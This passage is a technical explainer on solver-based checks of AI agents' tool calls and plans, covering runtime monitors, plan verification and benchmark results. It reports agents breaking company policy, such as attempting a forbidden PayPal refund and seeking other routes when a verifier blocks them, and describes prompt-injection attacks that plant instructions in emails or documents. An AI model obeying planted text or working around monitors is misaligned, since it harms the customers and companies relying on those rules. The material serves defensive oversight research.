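The solver returns "unsatisfiable" with the core A, B and E. The agent can conclude that adding a flown check or changing the refund won't help. A is a fact and B is a hard constraint, so the agent can only give up E, for example by offering to move the flight. Without the core, the agent might have tried the same cancellation in a different order.

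When a plan fails, the planner needs the counterexample, which contains a booking that the plan handles wrongly. The core is useful when the planner can't find any plan, because it contains the requirements that conflict. To get a readable core from Z3, the engineer labels each constraint when adding it, using a command described in the slides *Programming Z3*.

A core is not always as small as possible, and there can be more than one. If the passenger had also flown, the flown status, C and E would form a second core. The airline would discover this second obstacle only after waiving the 24-hour rule for this passenger.

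### Planning as satisfiability

Solvers can also generate plans. In 1992 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed translating a planning problem into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a plan of a given length exists. *Planning and SAT* (Rintanen, 2021) describes the translation and later improvements.

Take a booking that is four hours old and unflown. The model of the world has four facts (looked up, checked, cancelled, refunded) and four actions that make them true in that order, each requiring the fact before it. For a plan of $k$ steps, the formula has a separate copy of every fact for each moment from 0 to $k$, and of every action for each step. The clauses express the following:

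- Initial state: at moment 0 all four facts are false.
- Preconditions: if the agent cancels at step $t$, *checked* is true at moment $t$.
- Effects: if the agent cancels at step $t$, *cancelled* is true at moment $t+1$.
- Frame axioms: a fact changes only if the agent takes an action that can change it.
- The agent takes exactly one action at each step.
- Goal: at moment $k$, *cancelled* and *refunded* are true.

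The frame axioms must be written out because without them the solver could satisfy the goal by setting *refunded* to true at the last step, even if no action caused the change.

To find the shortest plan, the planner tries $k = 0, 1, 2$ and so on until the formula is satisfiable, as *A Good Snowman is Hard to Plan* (2023) describes. Here the first four formulas are unsatisfiable, so no plan has fewer than four steps. With $k = 4$ the formula has 36 variables and one solution: look up, check, cancel, refund. SMT solvers that support optimisation can search for the plan with the lowest total action cost instead of the shortest plan.

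The same formula can test an agent's proposed plan. The engineer fixes the action variables to match the proposal, and unit propagation fills in the facts. If the agent left out the check, the solver reaches a conflict at the cancellation. Bounded model checking, which followed soon after Kautz and Selman's work, uses the same formula but replaces the goal with a violation of the rule.

This basic kind of planning assumes one known starting state and actions whose outcomes are certain. The four-step plan relies on the flown check coming back clear. It is harder to determine whether there is a branching plan that follows the rules for every possible booking, and Rintanen describes extensions of SAT that can express this question.

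Planning as satisfiability has gone in and out of favor. Kautz, in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, recalls that the 1992 proposal seemed useful mainly for generating interesting SAT problems. In 1996 the planner Satplan proved competitive. A few years later other methods looked far better, and many researchers dismissed Satplan's success as a fluke until the planner surprised them by winning a competition.

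Plan length matters a great deal, because even the shortest plan for a problem can be exponentially long in the size of the problem. Rintanen argues that this rarely matters in practice, since most practical problems have fairly short plans. But proving that no plan exists can be hard even for tiny problems. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) used a SAT solver to find how long the shortest plan can get when every action has one precondition and one effect. With six true/false facts, the solver proved that the maximum is 39 actions. With seven, it found a problem that needs 50 actions but could not prove that 50 is the maximum.

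### Verifying a program

A loop may run any number of times, so a formula with a fixed number of steps can't cover every run of a program. Program verifiers use a method that goes back to Robert Floyd and C. A. R. Hoare in the late 1960s, in which programmers attach logical statements to points in the code. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, turns these statements into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver.

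Suppose the airline's payment system limits the size of each transfer, so an agent writes a function that refunds a fare in parts:

```
method PayOut(fare: int, limit: int) returns (paid: int)
  requires fare >= 0 && limit > 0
  ensures paid == fare
{
  paid := 0;
  while paid < fare
    invariant 0 <= paid <= fare
  {
    var part := if fare - paid < limit then fare - paid else limit;
    paid := paid + part;
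  }
}
```

The line that begins with `requires` is the precondition, which must hold whenever another part of the program calls the function. The line that begins with `ensures` is the postcondition, which the function guarantees when it finishes. The loop invariant is a statement that must be true before the first pass and after every pass. Dafny generates formulas called verification conditions, and if all of them are valid, the function meets its specification. The main ones here are:

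- On entry: $\text{fare} \ge 0 \wedge \text{limit} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le 0 \le \text{fare}$
- On each pass: $0 \le \text{paid} < \text{fare} \wedge \text{limit} > 0 \wedge \text{part} = \min(\text{limit}, \text{fare} - \text{paid}) \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le \text{paid} + \text{part} \le \text{fare}$
- On exit: $0 \le \text{paid} \le \text{fare} \wedge \text{paid} \ge \text{fare} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{paid} = \text{fare}$

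Dafny also checks that the loop terminates. The loop ends because each pass pays out something and brings the total closer to the fare. The solver negates each condition and finds the negation unsatisfiable. The proof covers a refund paid in one part or a thousand, because the second condition applies to any pass.

If the agent had not allowed for a smaller last part and had written `paid := paid + limit`, the second condition would fail. With a fare of 100, a limit of 60 and 60 already paid, the next pass would bring the total to 120. The solver can find these numbers without running the function.

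Dafny can also reject correct code. If the agent deletes the invariant from the correct function, Dafny can prove only that `paid` is at least `fare` when the loop ends. That would allow a fare of 100 with 120 paid, so Dafny cannot prove the postcondition, even though the function never overpays. Finding good invariants is often the hardest part of verifying a program, and a rejection may mean only that one is missing.

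He et al. use Dafny to verify agents' plans, and they reject plans with loops so that they don't need loop invariants. Their verifier goes through the plan and tracks what is known at each step. Before a tool call it must prove the tool's precondition, and after the call it assumes the postcondition. It must also prove that the plan can't get stuck. If a plan cancels when hrs < 24 and refuses when hrs > 24, the solver returns hrs = 24, for which the plan has no next step.

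A formula about the current values of variables has no record of the past, so to check rules about order, He and colleagues add a log for each tool that a rule mentions. The logs exist only in the proof, and each entry holds a step number, the inputs and the result. At each point where the plan can end, Dafny has to prove the formula for Rule 1 over these logs, with "earlier" translated as a smaller step number. On the faulty plan, the proof fails because the flown-check log is always empty and the cancellation log is not. The system then tells the planner which rule failed and asks for a repaired plan.

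### When the solver fails

A solver can also return "unknown" or reach its time limit. This risk depends partly on the arithmetic in the rules. A handbook chapter also called *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2021) explains that some procedures can always settle whole-number formulas that use addition but never multiply one unknown by another. That guarantee covers a rule that refunds 80% of the fare, because the percentage is fixed. It does not cover a rule that multiplies the fare by a percentage returned by a tool, because both numbers are unknown. If the percentage can only be 0, 50 or 80, the designer can split the rule into three cases, each with a fixed percentage. Quantifiers ("for every call...") cause similar problems, and *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) notes that SMT solvers accept some undecidable classes of formula.

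A sound gate accepts a plan only when the solver returns "unsatisfiable", because blocking only on "satisfiable" would let through plans on which the solver gives no answer. The system built by He and colleagues relaxes this rule: if the planner can't produce a fully verified plan within eight retries, the system uses the best partly verified one. It can do this because a second gate checks each call against the rules as the agent attempts it.

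The solver may also be wrong. A wrong "satisfiable" is easy to catch, because anyone can put the returned values into the formula and check whether it is true. A gate accepts a plan when the solver answers "unsatisfiable", but that answer comes with no values to check.

Researchers therefore made SAT solvers produce a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a much simpler program can check. In the most common format, DRAT, the certificate consists largely of the learned clauses in order. To check the clause ¬f ∨ a from the earlier example, the checker assumes that f is true and a is false, then applies unit propagation. Clause 4 makes g false, clause 5 makes h false and clause 6 fails, so the learned clause does follow. If every clause passes and the list ends in a contradiction, the formula is unsatisfiable, even if the solver has bugs. Programmers have formally verified some of these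 checkers. One certificate, for a problem about Pythagorean triples, took up about 200 terabytes, but a query about a plan with a dozen steps should produce a small one.

SMT certificates are harder to check because a theory lemma such as "a number that is at most 20 is at most 24" doesn't follow from the other clauses, so the checker needs some arithmetic to confirm it. Researchers are extending certificates one theory at a time. *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) covers theories in which making more inputs true can only change the answer in one direction. For example, adding roads to a map never makes a place unreachable.

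A certificate proves only that this formula has no solution. If the translation from plan to formula left out a clause or added a wrong one, the certificate is still valid, and the gate can accept a wrong plan. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) proves the translation itself correct, but only for problems where the starting state is completely known and no action's effects depend on the state in which it is taken. A tool that refunds a valid card but issues a voucher for an expired one would not be covered unless the designer split it into two actions.

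## The case for checking each action as it is attempted

A gate can check a whole plan in advance only if the agent writes one, and many agents don't. They call a tool, read the result, talk to the customer and then choose the next call. An airline passenger who asks for a refund may decide halfway through to move the flight instead. People who build runtime monitors, which check each action as the agent attempts it, therefore put the gate between the agent and its tools. The agent can change the airline's records only by calling a tool, so a monitor that intercepts every call doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

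The monitor also has to sit outside the agent, because text can mislead the agent. Richardson of AWS, quoted in VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore*, gave the example of a company that lets its agent refund up to $100 and requires a human for anything larger. If the company puts this rule only in the agent's instructions, an attacker can use prompt injection, planting text in a message or document that persuades the agent to ignore the rule. The same text has no effect on a program that compares the refund amount with $100. AWS adds that the approach scales only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

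The argument is strongest when the monitor takes its facts from the call or from the company's records. In several designs, a language model extracts them from the conversation instead, which brings back some of the risk.

### One tool call through a solver

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, describe a monitor from the University of Washington that uses the SMT solver Z3 to check each call. Before the agent starts work, people translate the company's policy into formulas with a language model's help. The formulas contain variables for the facts an agent can observe and for the inputs to its tools, and a true/false variable that is true when the policy permits the call. For the airline's fuller cancellation policy, a simplified version would be:

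$$\text{allowed} \leftrightarrow \neg\text{flown} \wedge \big(\text{hrs} \le 24 \vee \text{business} \vee (\text{insured} \wedge \text{covered})\big)$$

Here *covered* means that the passenger is cancelling because of illness or weather. An expert also writes a schema for each tool, listing the variables that need values before the check. Tools that the policy always permits have an empty schema and skip the check.

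Suppose an economy passenger without insurance asks to cancel an unflown booking made 30 hours ago, and the agent gives in and calls the cancellation tool.

1. The monitor intercepts the call and finds the schema for cancellations.
2. A language model reads the conversation and the call's inputs and fills in the values: hrs = 30, and *flown*, *business* and *insured* all false.
3. The monitor adds these values to the policy, along with the statement that *allowed* is true.
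4. Z3 finds that no values satisfy everything together and returns "unsatisfiable", so the monitor blocks the call.
5. The agent receives the unsatisfiable core, which contains the rule, the booking's age, the ticket class and the lack of insurance. It can revise its plan up to three times before the conversation returns to the passenger.

Had the passenger held a business-class ticket, Z3 would have returned "satisfiable" and the tool would have run.

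This monitor's solver searches for a way to reconcile the call with the policy, so a result of "unsatisfiable" blocks the call. In a plan check, the solver searches for a violation, and the same result means that the plan has passed. If the policy's rules contradict each other, the monitor blocks every call, which the airline would soon notice, instead of letting everything through.

This monitor lets bad calls through when a fact is missing or a rule is too weak. If nobody had looked up the flown status, Z3 could set *flown* to false and permit the call. The schema exists to prevent this. Weak rules are harder to spot. In an early version of the policy, drafted by an AWS tool, the cancellation rule was in effect the implication $\text{hrs} \le 24 \rightarrow \text{allowed}$. This permits cancellations within 24 hours but doesn't forbid later ones, because when hrs = 30 the formula doesn't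 constrain *allowed*. The solver therefore passed cancellations that the policy ruled out, and the team had to tighten such rules by hand.

Winston and colleagues tested the finished monitor on the airline part of τ²-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark. This part has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy document. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, GPT-4o extracted the values for the solver, and the agent attempted each task four times. The share of invalid write calls, the ones that change records, fell from about half without the monitor to 29% with it. The agent also made somewhat fewer correct write calls with the monitor.

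Overall success was only slightly higher with the monitor. The larger gain was in consistency, which the benchmark measures as the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all $k$ attempts. As $k$ rose from one to four, this score fell by 40% without the monitor and by 26% with it.

A solver checked every write call, yet 29% were still invalid. Winston and colleagues don't break these calls down by cause, but there are at least two possible causes. A call can obey every rule and still be wrong for the task, as when the agent cancels the wrong one of two eligible bookings. GPT-4o could also misread a value, so that Z3 correctly checks the rules against false booking details. For example, a call based on a passenger's false claim to hold a business-class ticket might be approved unless the monitor takes the ticket class from the reservation record.

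### Proving the rule instead of the call

When every value is known, a monitor can check a rule without a solver. AgentSpec, an earlier system, works this way. The developer writes rules that each consist of a trigger, a condition and a response, such as "when the agent tries to cancel, if the booking is more than 24 hours old, reject the call". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared AgentSpec with other monitors on agents that used open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The agents' average conformance to policy rose from 37.79% with no monitor to 82.27% with AgentSpec. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues argue that such systems fall short partly because their rules can't refer to the state of the tools, such as whether an order belongs to the customer asking about it.

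A developer can also make a mistake in the rule itself. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), from Google researchers, describes a system that tries to rule this out before the agent runs. A language model turns a request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses" into a Python function that permits or denies an action, and writes preconditions and postconditions for it. The system asks the user about ambiguities in the request, generates and runs tests, and then uses the program verifier Nagini to prove that the function meets its conditions. When a test or a proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the function. Because the proof is finished before the agent starts, the monitor only has to run the function while the agent is working.

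Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in an agent's input, its tools' results or its memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 51.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A language model that judged each action directly also stopped every attack, but the agent completed 63.3% of its original tasks with VeriGuard and 40.2% with the judge. On the other three models tested, VeriGuard's lead over the judge in task completion was between 12 and 17 percentage points.

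These results provide little evidence about the value of the proofs. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the formal verification step, so the proofs had no attacks left to stop. Proofs protect against rare inputs that nobody tested, and benchmarks like this one contain few of those.

A function proved to satisfy its conditions can also make the wrong decision, because a language model wrote those conditions and fills in the function's arguments. On a test in which certain users may not perform certain actions on the web, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions, but about one in eleven of the actions it blocked was permitted.

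### Checking while the model writes

VeriGuard and the University of Washington monitor both check a tool call only once it is complete. Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, checks the call while the model is writing it.

Agent-C's rules govern the sequence of an agent's actions and whether they match the company's records. One rule for an online shop requires the agent to look up the customer's user ID before it opens an order, and requires that ID to match the order's owner. The monitor gets the owner from the shop's database, through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply, so no language model has to extract it from the conversation. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, even though its instructions included the refund policy. Agent-C compared the requested payment method with the order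 record and blocked the refund, and the agent passed the customer to a human.

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, and for each one it computes how likely every possible next token is. Agent-C can use these probabilities when the model is open-weight. The model writes a tool's name and then its inputs, and Agent-C has it rewrite any input of the wrong type. When the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run and uses Z3 to check whether that record can still satisfy the rules. If it can't, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name and has the model write another, with a penalty against repeating the first. The forbidden call never reaches the tool, and the model often goes on to write a permitted call, such as one that looks up the customer's ID.

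Providers of closed models don't reveal all of these probabilities, so with those models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again, which takes more computation. If the model still hasn't produced a permitted call after a fixed number of attempts, Agent-C records an error message for the agent to read at its next step.

If a rule requires a refund after every cancellation, the agent has not broken it by cancelling, because the refund may still follow. Agent-C therefore permits a call if at least one continuation of the run would satisfy the rules. When the agent tries to finish, the run ends normally only if the actions already taken satisfy the rules. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally obeys its specification.

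Checking each action as it is attempted doesn't prove that every run can end normally. Suppose a refund also requires a manager's approval. When the agent cancels, Z3 can find a continuation in which the manager approves, so Agent-C permits the cancellation. If the manager then refuses, the passenger has lost the booking and gets no refund, even though Agent-C permitted each call. He et al. also use a runtime monitor, but only as a second gate after a check of the whole plan.

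Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and on 34 extra tasks in which the customer tries to make the agent break a rule. Conformance was 100% with every model, compared with an average of 80.56% for agents that used closed models without a monitor. The score is perfect largely because the agent can't make a call that the solver rejects. The share of tasks completed is more informative, because Agent-C could easily have lowered it.

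### Rules in production

AWS made a monitor of this kind generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Companies write rules in Cedar, a policy language, or in English that the service converts to Cedar. A gateway checks every tool call against these rules. AWS stresses in its documentation that these checks run outside the agent's code, so the controls work however a developer built the agent.

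Greenlight, a service that AWS previewed in December, helps companies write the rules. A language model drafts them from customer-selected sources such as procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for paths by which an agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Help Net Security reports that teams can also see which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked. An airline considering a ban on refunds above $500, for example, could see how many legitimate refunds the rule would have blocked last month. After deployment, Greenlight can propose rule changes for people to review, based on the agent's recent activity. Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to verify that its agents follow company policies.

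AWS promises that agents with Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks", in an announcement quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026). Whether they can depends heavily on the people who approve the rules. ITWeb reports that Greenlight also infers rules from agents' past behavior to capture unwritten practices. If an airline's agents have been waiving the 24-hour rule for months, a model that learns from their records might propose a rule that allows the waivers.

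In August 2026, Google released a tool for checking access rules themselves. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces it as a way to trust rules that AI agents write. The tool takes rules in CEL (Common Expression Language), a small language for conditions such as "admit this request only if someone has approved it", and translates them into formulas for Z3.

In one of Google's examples, a rule opens ports 80 and 443 only in production systems. An agent simplifies the rule and drops a pair of brackets, so it now reads "production and port 80, or port 443". Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", this opens port 443 everywhere. The verifier compares the two versions and returns a request they treat differently, one for port 443 outside production. Tests that covered only production would have passed.

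Even if an ordinary program checks the calls, a solver is useful for determining whether any possible call could get past the rule.

When a rule relies on a custom function that the tool can't translate, the tool returns "Inconclusive" instead of reporting a violation that might be false. Google says this keeps its violation reports free of false positives. A sound gate has to reject inconclusive rules, just as it has to reject a solver's "unknown".

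Google also offers a monitor for individual tool calls, but its verdicts come from a language model. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) quotes a Google engineer's warning that the verdicts may vary.

### Blocking a step does not finish the task

The main criticism of runtime monitors is that they can stop a bad step but can't supply a good one. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same τ-bench tasks with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The study compared a plain agent with versions whose verifier could reject an action and send it back for revision up to three times. Over 2,970 runs, it measured the overall success rate and the safe success rate, which counts only successes within the rules.

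The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. The table shows results for the version in which the verifier had the full policy.

| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
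| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The agents often looked for other routes to the goal instead of following the required procedure, and most of the tasks they completed involved a violation. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, which is the "tax" in the paper's title. Sah and colleagues conclude that the verifiers were good at spotting violations, but the agents were bad at finding a permitted alternative afterwards.

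But the study is weaker evidence about exact monitors than this suggests. Safe success was only 0% to 2.6% without any verifier, so these agents could hardly do the tasks properly even when nothing blocked them. Being blocked also didn't make them much worse. Among agents with a verifier, runs with no rejections or tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs whose only trouble was a rejection.

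The verifier was also a language model reading the conversation, not a solver applying fixed rules. If it had stopped 94% of violations, one would expect more than 0.6% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs to succeed cleanly, since 21.5% succeeded overall. Part of the explanation may be that, as Sah and colleagues point out, a verifier reading text struggles to tell whether an identifier in a call came from the company's database. They propose a program that traces every identifier back to an earlier tool result. It would enforce an exact rule about order, much like those Agent-C enforces.

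Agent-C's results address this more directly. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so their measure amounts to the safe success rate. With Agent-C, it rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The gain was much larger for a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, which went from 25.52% to 53.31% on the retail tasks. AgentSpec raised that model's rate to 37.39%, while DynaGuard, a monitor that uses a language model as its judge, lowered it to 9.57%.

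A run that breaks a rule already counts as a failure on this measure, so a monitor can't lower the score by interrupting it, and the score improves if the agent then finds a permitted way to finish. The monitor's main risk is blocking correct calls, which probably happened with DynaGuard. But GPT-5 failed nearly 30% of the tasks with perfect conformance, and a gate can do little about errors that break no rule.

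What the agent learns when the monitor blocks a call also makes a large difference. Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses to a violation, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on their benchmark of attacks:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Block the action | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call, with no explanation | 0.0% | 44.6% |
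| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the tool call, name the rule and ask for a new plan | 0.0% | 63.3% |

With no defence, the same agent completed 42.1% of its tasks under attack. Blocking bad actions without explanation therefore made it slightly less useful, while blocking them and explaining why made it much more useful. Explaining without blocking helped the agent nearly as much, but about one attack in eight succeeded.

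### Gates that may abstain

Monitors also stop tasks by blocking actions that were fine. One remedy is to let the gate abstain when its evidence is weak. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this on shell commands and file edits, which coding agents perform routinely.

For each command, the gate uses the shell's own parser to check that the command is well formed, looks for the program on the machine, and compares each option with the program's help text. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, the three checks together caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also rejected 10% of the valid ones. All of the false alarms came from the help-text check, because help texts are incomplete or hard to parse. The other two checks never rejected a valid command, and they caught every command that was malformed or named a nonexistent program. Together, these two kinds of error made up half of the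 invalid commands in the benchmark.

Althoubi had the gate abstain on one ambiguous class of options, which cut false alarms to 7%, and the gate missed no additional errors. But the benchmark contains no errors of that class, and on a real machine abstaining would sometimes let one through. In practice, Althoubi suggests that the two exact checks block commands and the option check only issue warnings. This blocks no valid commands, but it lets invalid options through with a warning.

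For edits, by contrast, the gate refuses when its check is inconclusive. If someone adds a line near the top of a file after an agent reads it, the agent's request to replace lines 40 to 52 overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line made 99.1% of edits that used line numbers corrupt the file silently. Edits that quote the text they replace are much safer, because if the text has moved or changed, the edit fails and the agent can read the file again. Althoubi's tool for applying edits also refuses when the quoted text is too short or matches in more than one place. In 8,320 trials, it silently applied one edit in the wrong place.

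When a gate can't determine whether an action is allowed, its default should depend on how much harm the action could do. An airline's monitor might permit a reservation lookup in that case, since a lookup changes nothing, but send a cancellation to a member of staff. A gate that permits undetermined actions is no longer sound, so the airline would have to decide for each tool whether it could accept that.

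Althoubi's tests cover single actions by agents that make honest mistakes and leave out agents that try to get around the gate. They show that a gate can avoid many false alarms, but they don't measure how many more tasks an agent would finish as a result.

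## The case for verifying the whole plan before it runs

A monitor that checks one call at a time can block a wrong step, but it can't detect that the agent will later leave out a required one. Suppose a company's security team uses an agent to handle alerts, and the agent must resolve every incident ticket it opens or pass it to specialists. Opening a ticket is allowed, and so is every call after it. A monitor that keeps a record of the run can flag the open ticket only when the agent tries to stop, and by then the agent may have no way left to close it.

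Steps that are each allowed can also lead to a dead end, as when an agent cancels a booking and a manager then refuses the refund. If the specification requires a refund after every cancellation, a checker that has the whole plan can find the branch where the manager refuses and reject the plan before the agent cancels anything. The planner can then revise the plan to request approval before cancelling.

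Verifying the whole plan also means the agent starts with a permitted way to finish. The agents that Sah and colleagues studied rarely found one after being blocked.

In *Guardians of the Agents*, Erik Meijer makes a security argument for the same order of work, "generate, verify, then execute". In his example, an email assistant reads a message with planted instructions to forward a summary of the inbox to an outsider. A monitor that blocks the outgoing email acts only after the agent has fetched and processed private mail. If the model writes its whole workflow before it reads any mail, the planted text can't add a step. Meijer concedes that nobody had formally measured how planning first affects an agent's ability to answer requests.

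In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) tested the foresight argument on security rules like the one about tickets. They took a safe plan for handling an alert and made seven unsafe variants by hand, each breaking a different rule. Their system turns a plan written in restricted Python into a state machine and runs the model checker nuXmv on it before the agent calls any tool. The system caught all seven variants, while a per-call check caught one.

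That per-call check was weak, though, because it tracked only whether data came from an untrusted source. Four of the variants put calls in the wrong order, such as cutting a computer off from the network before anyone had approved it. A monitor that keeps a record of the run, like Agent-C, could block those too. Only two variants left out a later step. For ordering errors, checking early mostly keeps the agent from completing a long investigation before discovering that its plan has no approval step.

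### A plan as a graph

He and colleagues built SOTERIA, the source of the airline example, around foresight and recovery. Its planner, a language model, writes each plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes (states) are the stages of a procedure and whose arrows (transitions) each make at most one tool call. An arrow may carry a guard, a true/false condition on the data collected so far, and the agent can follow the arrow only if the guard is true. A plan ends either in an accepting state, with the task done, or in a halting state, where the agent stops because it can't safely continue.

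The faulty cancellation plan has six states. The refund is left out here because SOTERIA can put it in a plan of its own.

| State | What the agent does | What the checker can assume on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | calls the reservation tool | the reservation number is valid |
| Compute age | calls the hours tool | the reservation tool's guarantee |
| Apply rules | goes to "Cancel" if hrs ≤ 24, to "Refused" if hrs > 24 | both tools' guarantees |
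| Cancel | calls the cancellation tool | both guarantees, and hrs ≤ 24 |
| Done (accepting) | nothing | the same, plus the cancellation tool's guarantee |
| Refused (halting) | nothing | both guarantees, and hrs > 24 |

The last column is the symbolic state, written $\Sigma(s)$, a formula that holds in every run that reaches state $s$. The checker computes it by following the arrows. If an arrow leaves $s$ with guard $g$ and calls tool $a$ with inputs $v$ and result $r$, the next state receives

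$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \wedge Q_a(v, r)$$

where $Q_a$ is the tool's postcondition. When several arrows lead to the same state, the checker joins their formulas with "or", because a run may arrive by any of them.

### The three checks

SOTERIA turns each check into verification conditions for Dafny:

- Tool contracts: every call must satisfy the tool's precondition $P_a$, so $\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P_a(v)$ must be valid for each call.
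- Progress: the plan must never get stuck. $\Sigma(s)$ must be satisfiable at every state before the end, or no run could reach that state. Where arrows with guards $g_1, \dots, g_n$ leave a state, $\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow (g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n)$ must be valid, so that at least one arrow is always open.
- Policy compliance: every policy rule must hold at every accepting and halting state, over the logs of the calls made on the way there.

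The faulty plan passes the progress check, because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. It also passes the contract check if the cancellation tool asks only for a valid reservation number. It fails on policy, because Rule 1, written over the logs, is false at "Done":

$$\forall i < |L_{\text{cancel}}|\;\; \exists j < |L_{\text{flown}}|:\; \text{step}_j < \text{step}_i \;\wedge\; \text{id}_j = \text{id}_i \;\wedge\; \text{result}_j = \text{true}$$

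Here $i$ runs over the logged cancellations and $j$ over the logged flown checks. There are no logged flown checks, so SOTERIA rejects the plan before the agent has looked up the reservation.

To repair the plan, the planner has to add the flown check and also branch on its answer.

Some rules concern where a value came from. To enforce the rule that a refund amount must derive from the reservation, the checker tags each variable with the tools whose results went into it. A plan with a made-up refund amount fails because a constant has no tags. But a plan that refunds ten times the recorded fare passes, since multiplying by a constant doesn't change a value's tags. Rejecting that plan would require another rule about the amount itself.

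### Repair and reusable parts

Each time a check fails, the planner also receives advice for that kind of mistake. Long plans fail more often, so SOTERIA divides them. Each standard procedure in the company's policy, such as cancelling or refunding, becomes a sub-plan with its own contract, which the system verifies once. Larger plans call these sub-plans as tools. For "cancel my booking and refund me", the planner only has to connect the two sub-plans and decide what happens if the cancellation halts.

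In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 planning rounds produced a fully verified plan when the planner had sub-plans, versus 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself. Nearly half of the plans with sub-plans passed on the first attempt, compared with under a quarter of the others.

SOTERIA checks the larger plan only against each sub-plan's contract, so a rule that spans two sub-plans, such as one refund per booking, has to appear in the contracts or be left to the runtime monitor.

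### When the agent leaves the plan

The agent that carries out the plan is a language model and may depart from the plan, so SOTERIA also monitors its tool calls. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the record of the run and evaluates the rules on the result, without a solver. When the agent finishes, the monitor also checks for missing required steps.

SOTERIA has two modes. In guided mode, the agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as answers arrive, and it may make any call the rules permit. Strict mode requires a fully verified plan, and the agent may make only the calls that the plan allows at each point. If a passenger asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, guided mode permits the extra lookup and strict mode blocks it.

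He et al. describe a run in strict mode in which the agent looks up the reservation and immediately tries to cancel it. SOTERIA blocks the cancellation and returns the action available at that point, which is checking whether the flight has been flown. The agent runs that check, computes that the booking is 12 hours old, and cancels. In guided mode, the agent gets the rule it broke and the remaining steps of the flowchart.

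### What the experiment found

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA in guided mode on 207 tasks with four models. The tasks came from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks. From Toolathlon, they chose 43 tasks involving files, documents and the command line. They compared SOTERIA with three runtime gates that don't use a plan: NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. SOTERIA has a single figure because its runs broke none of the rules.

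| Benchmark | Model | No gate | No gate, within the rules | Best rival, within the rules | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 70.0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
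| | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 38.6 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon (43 tasks) | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
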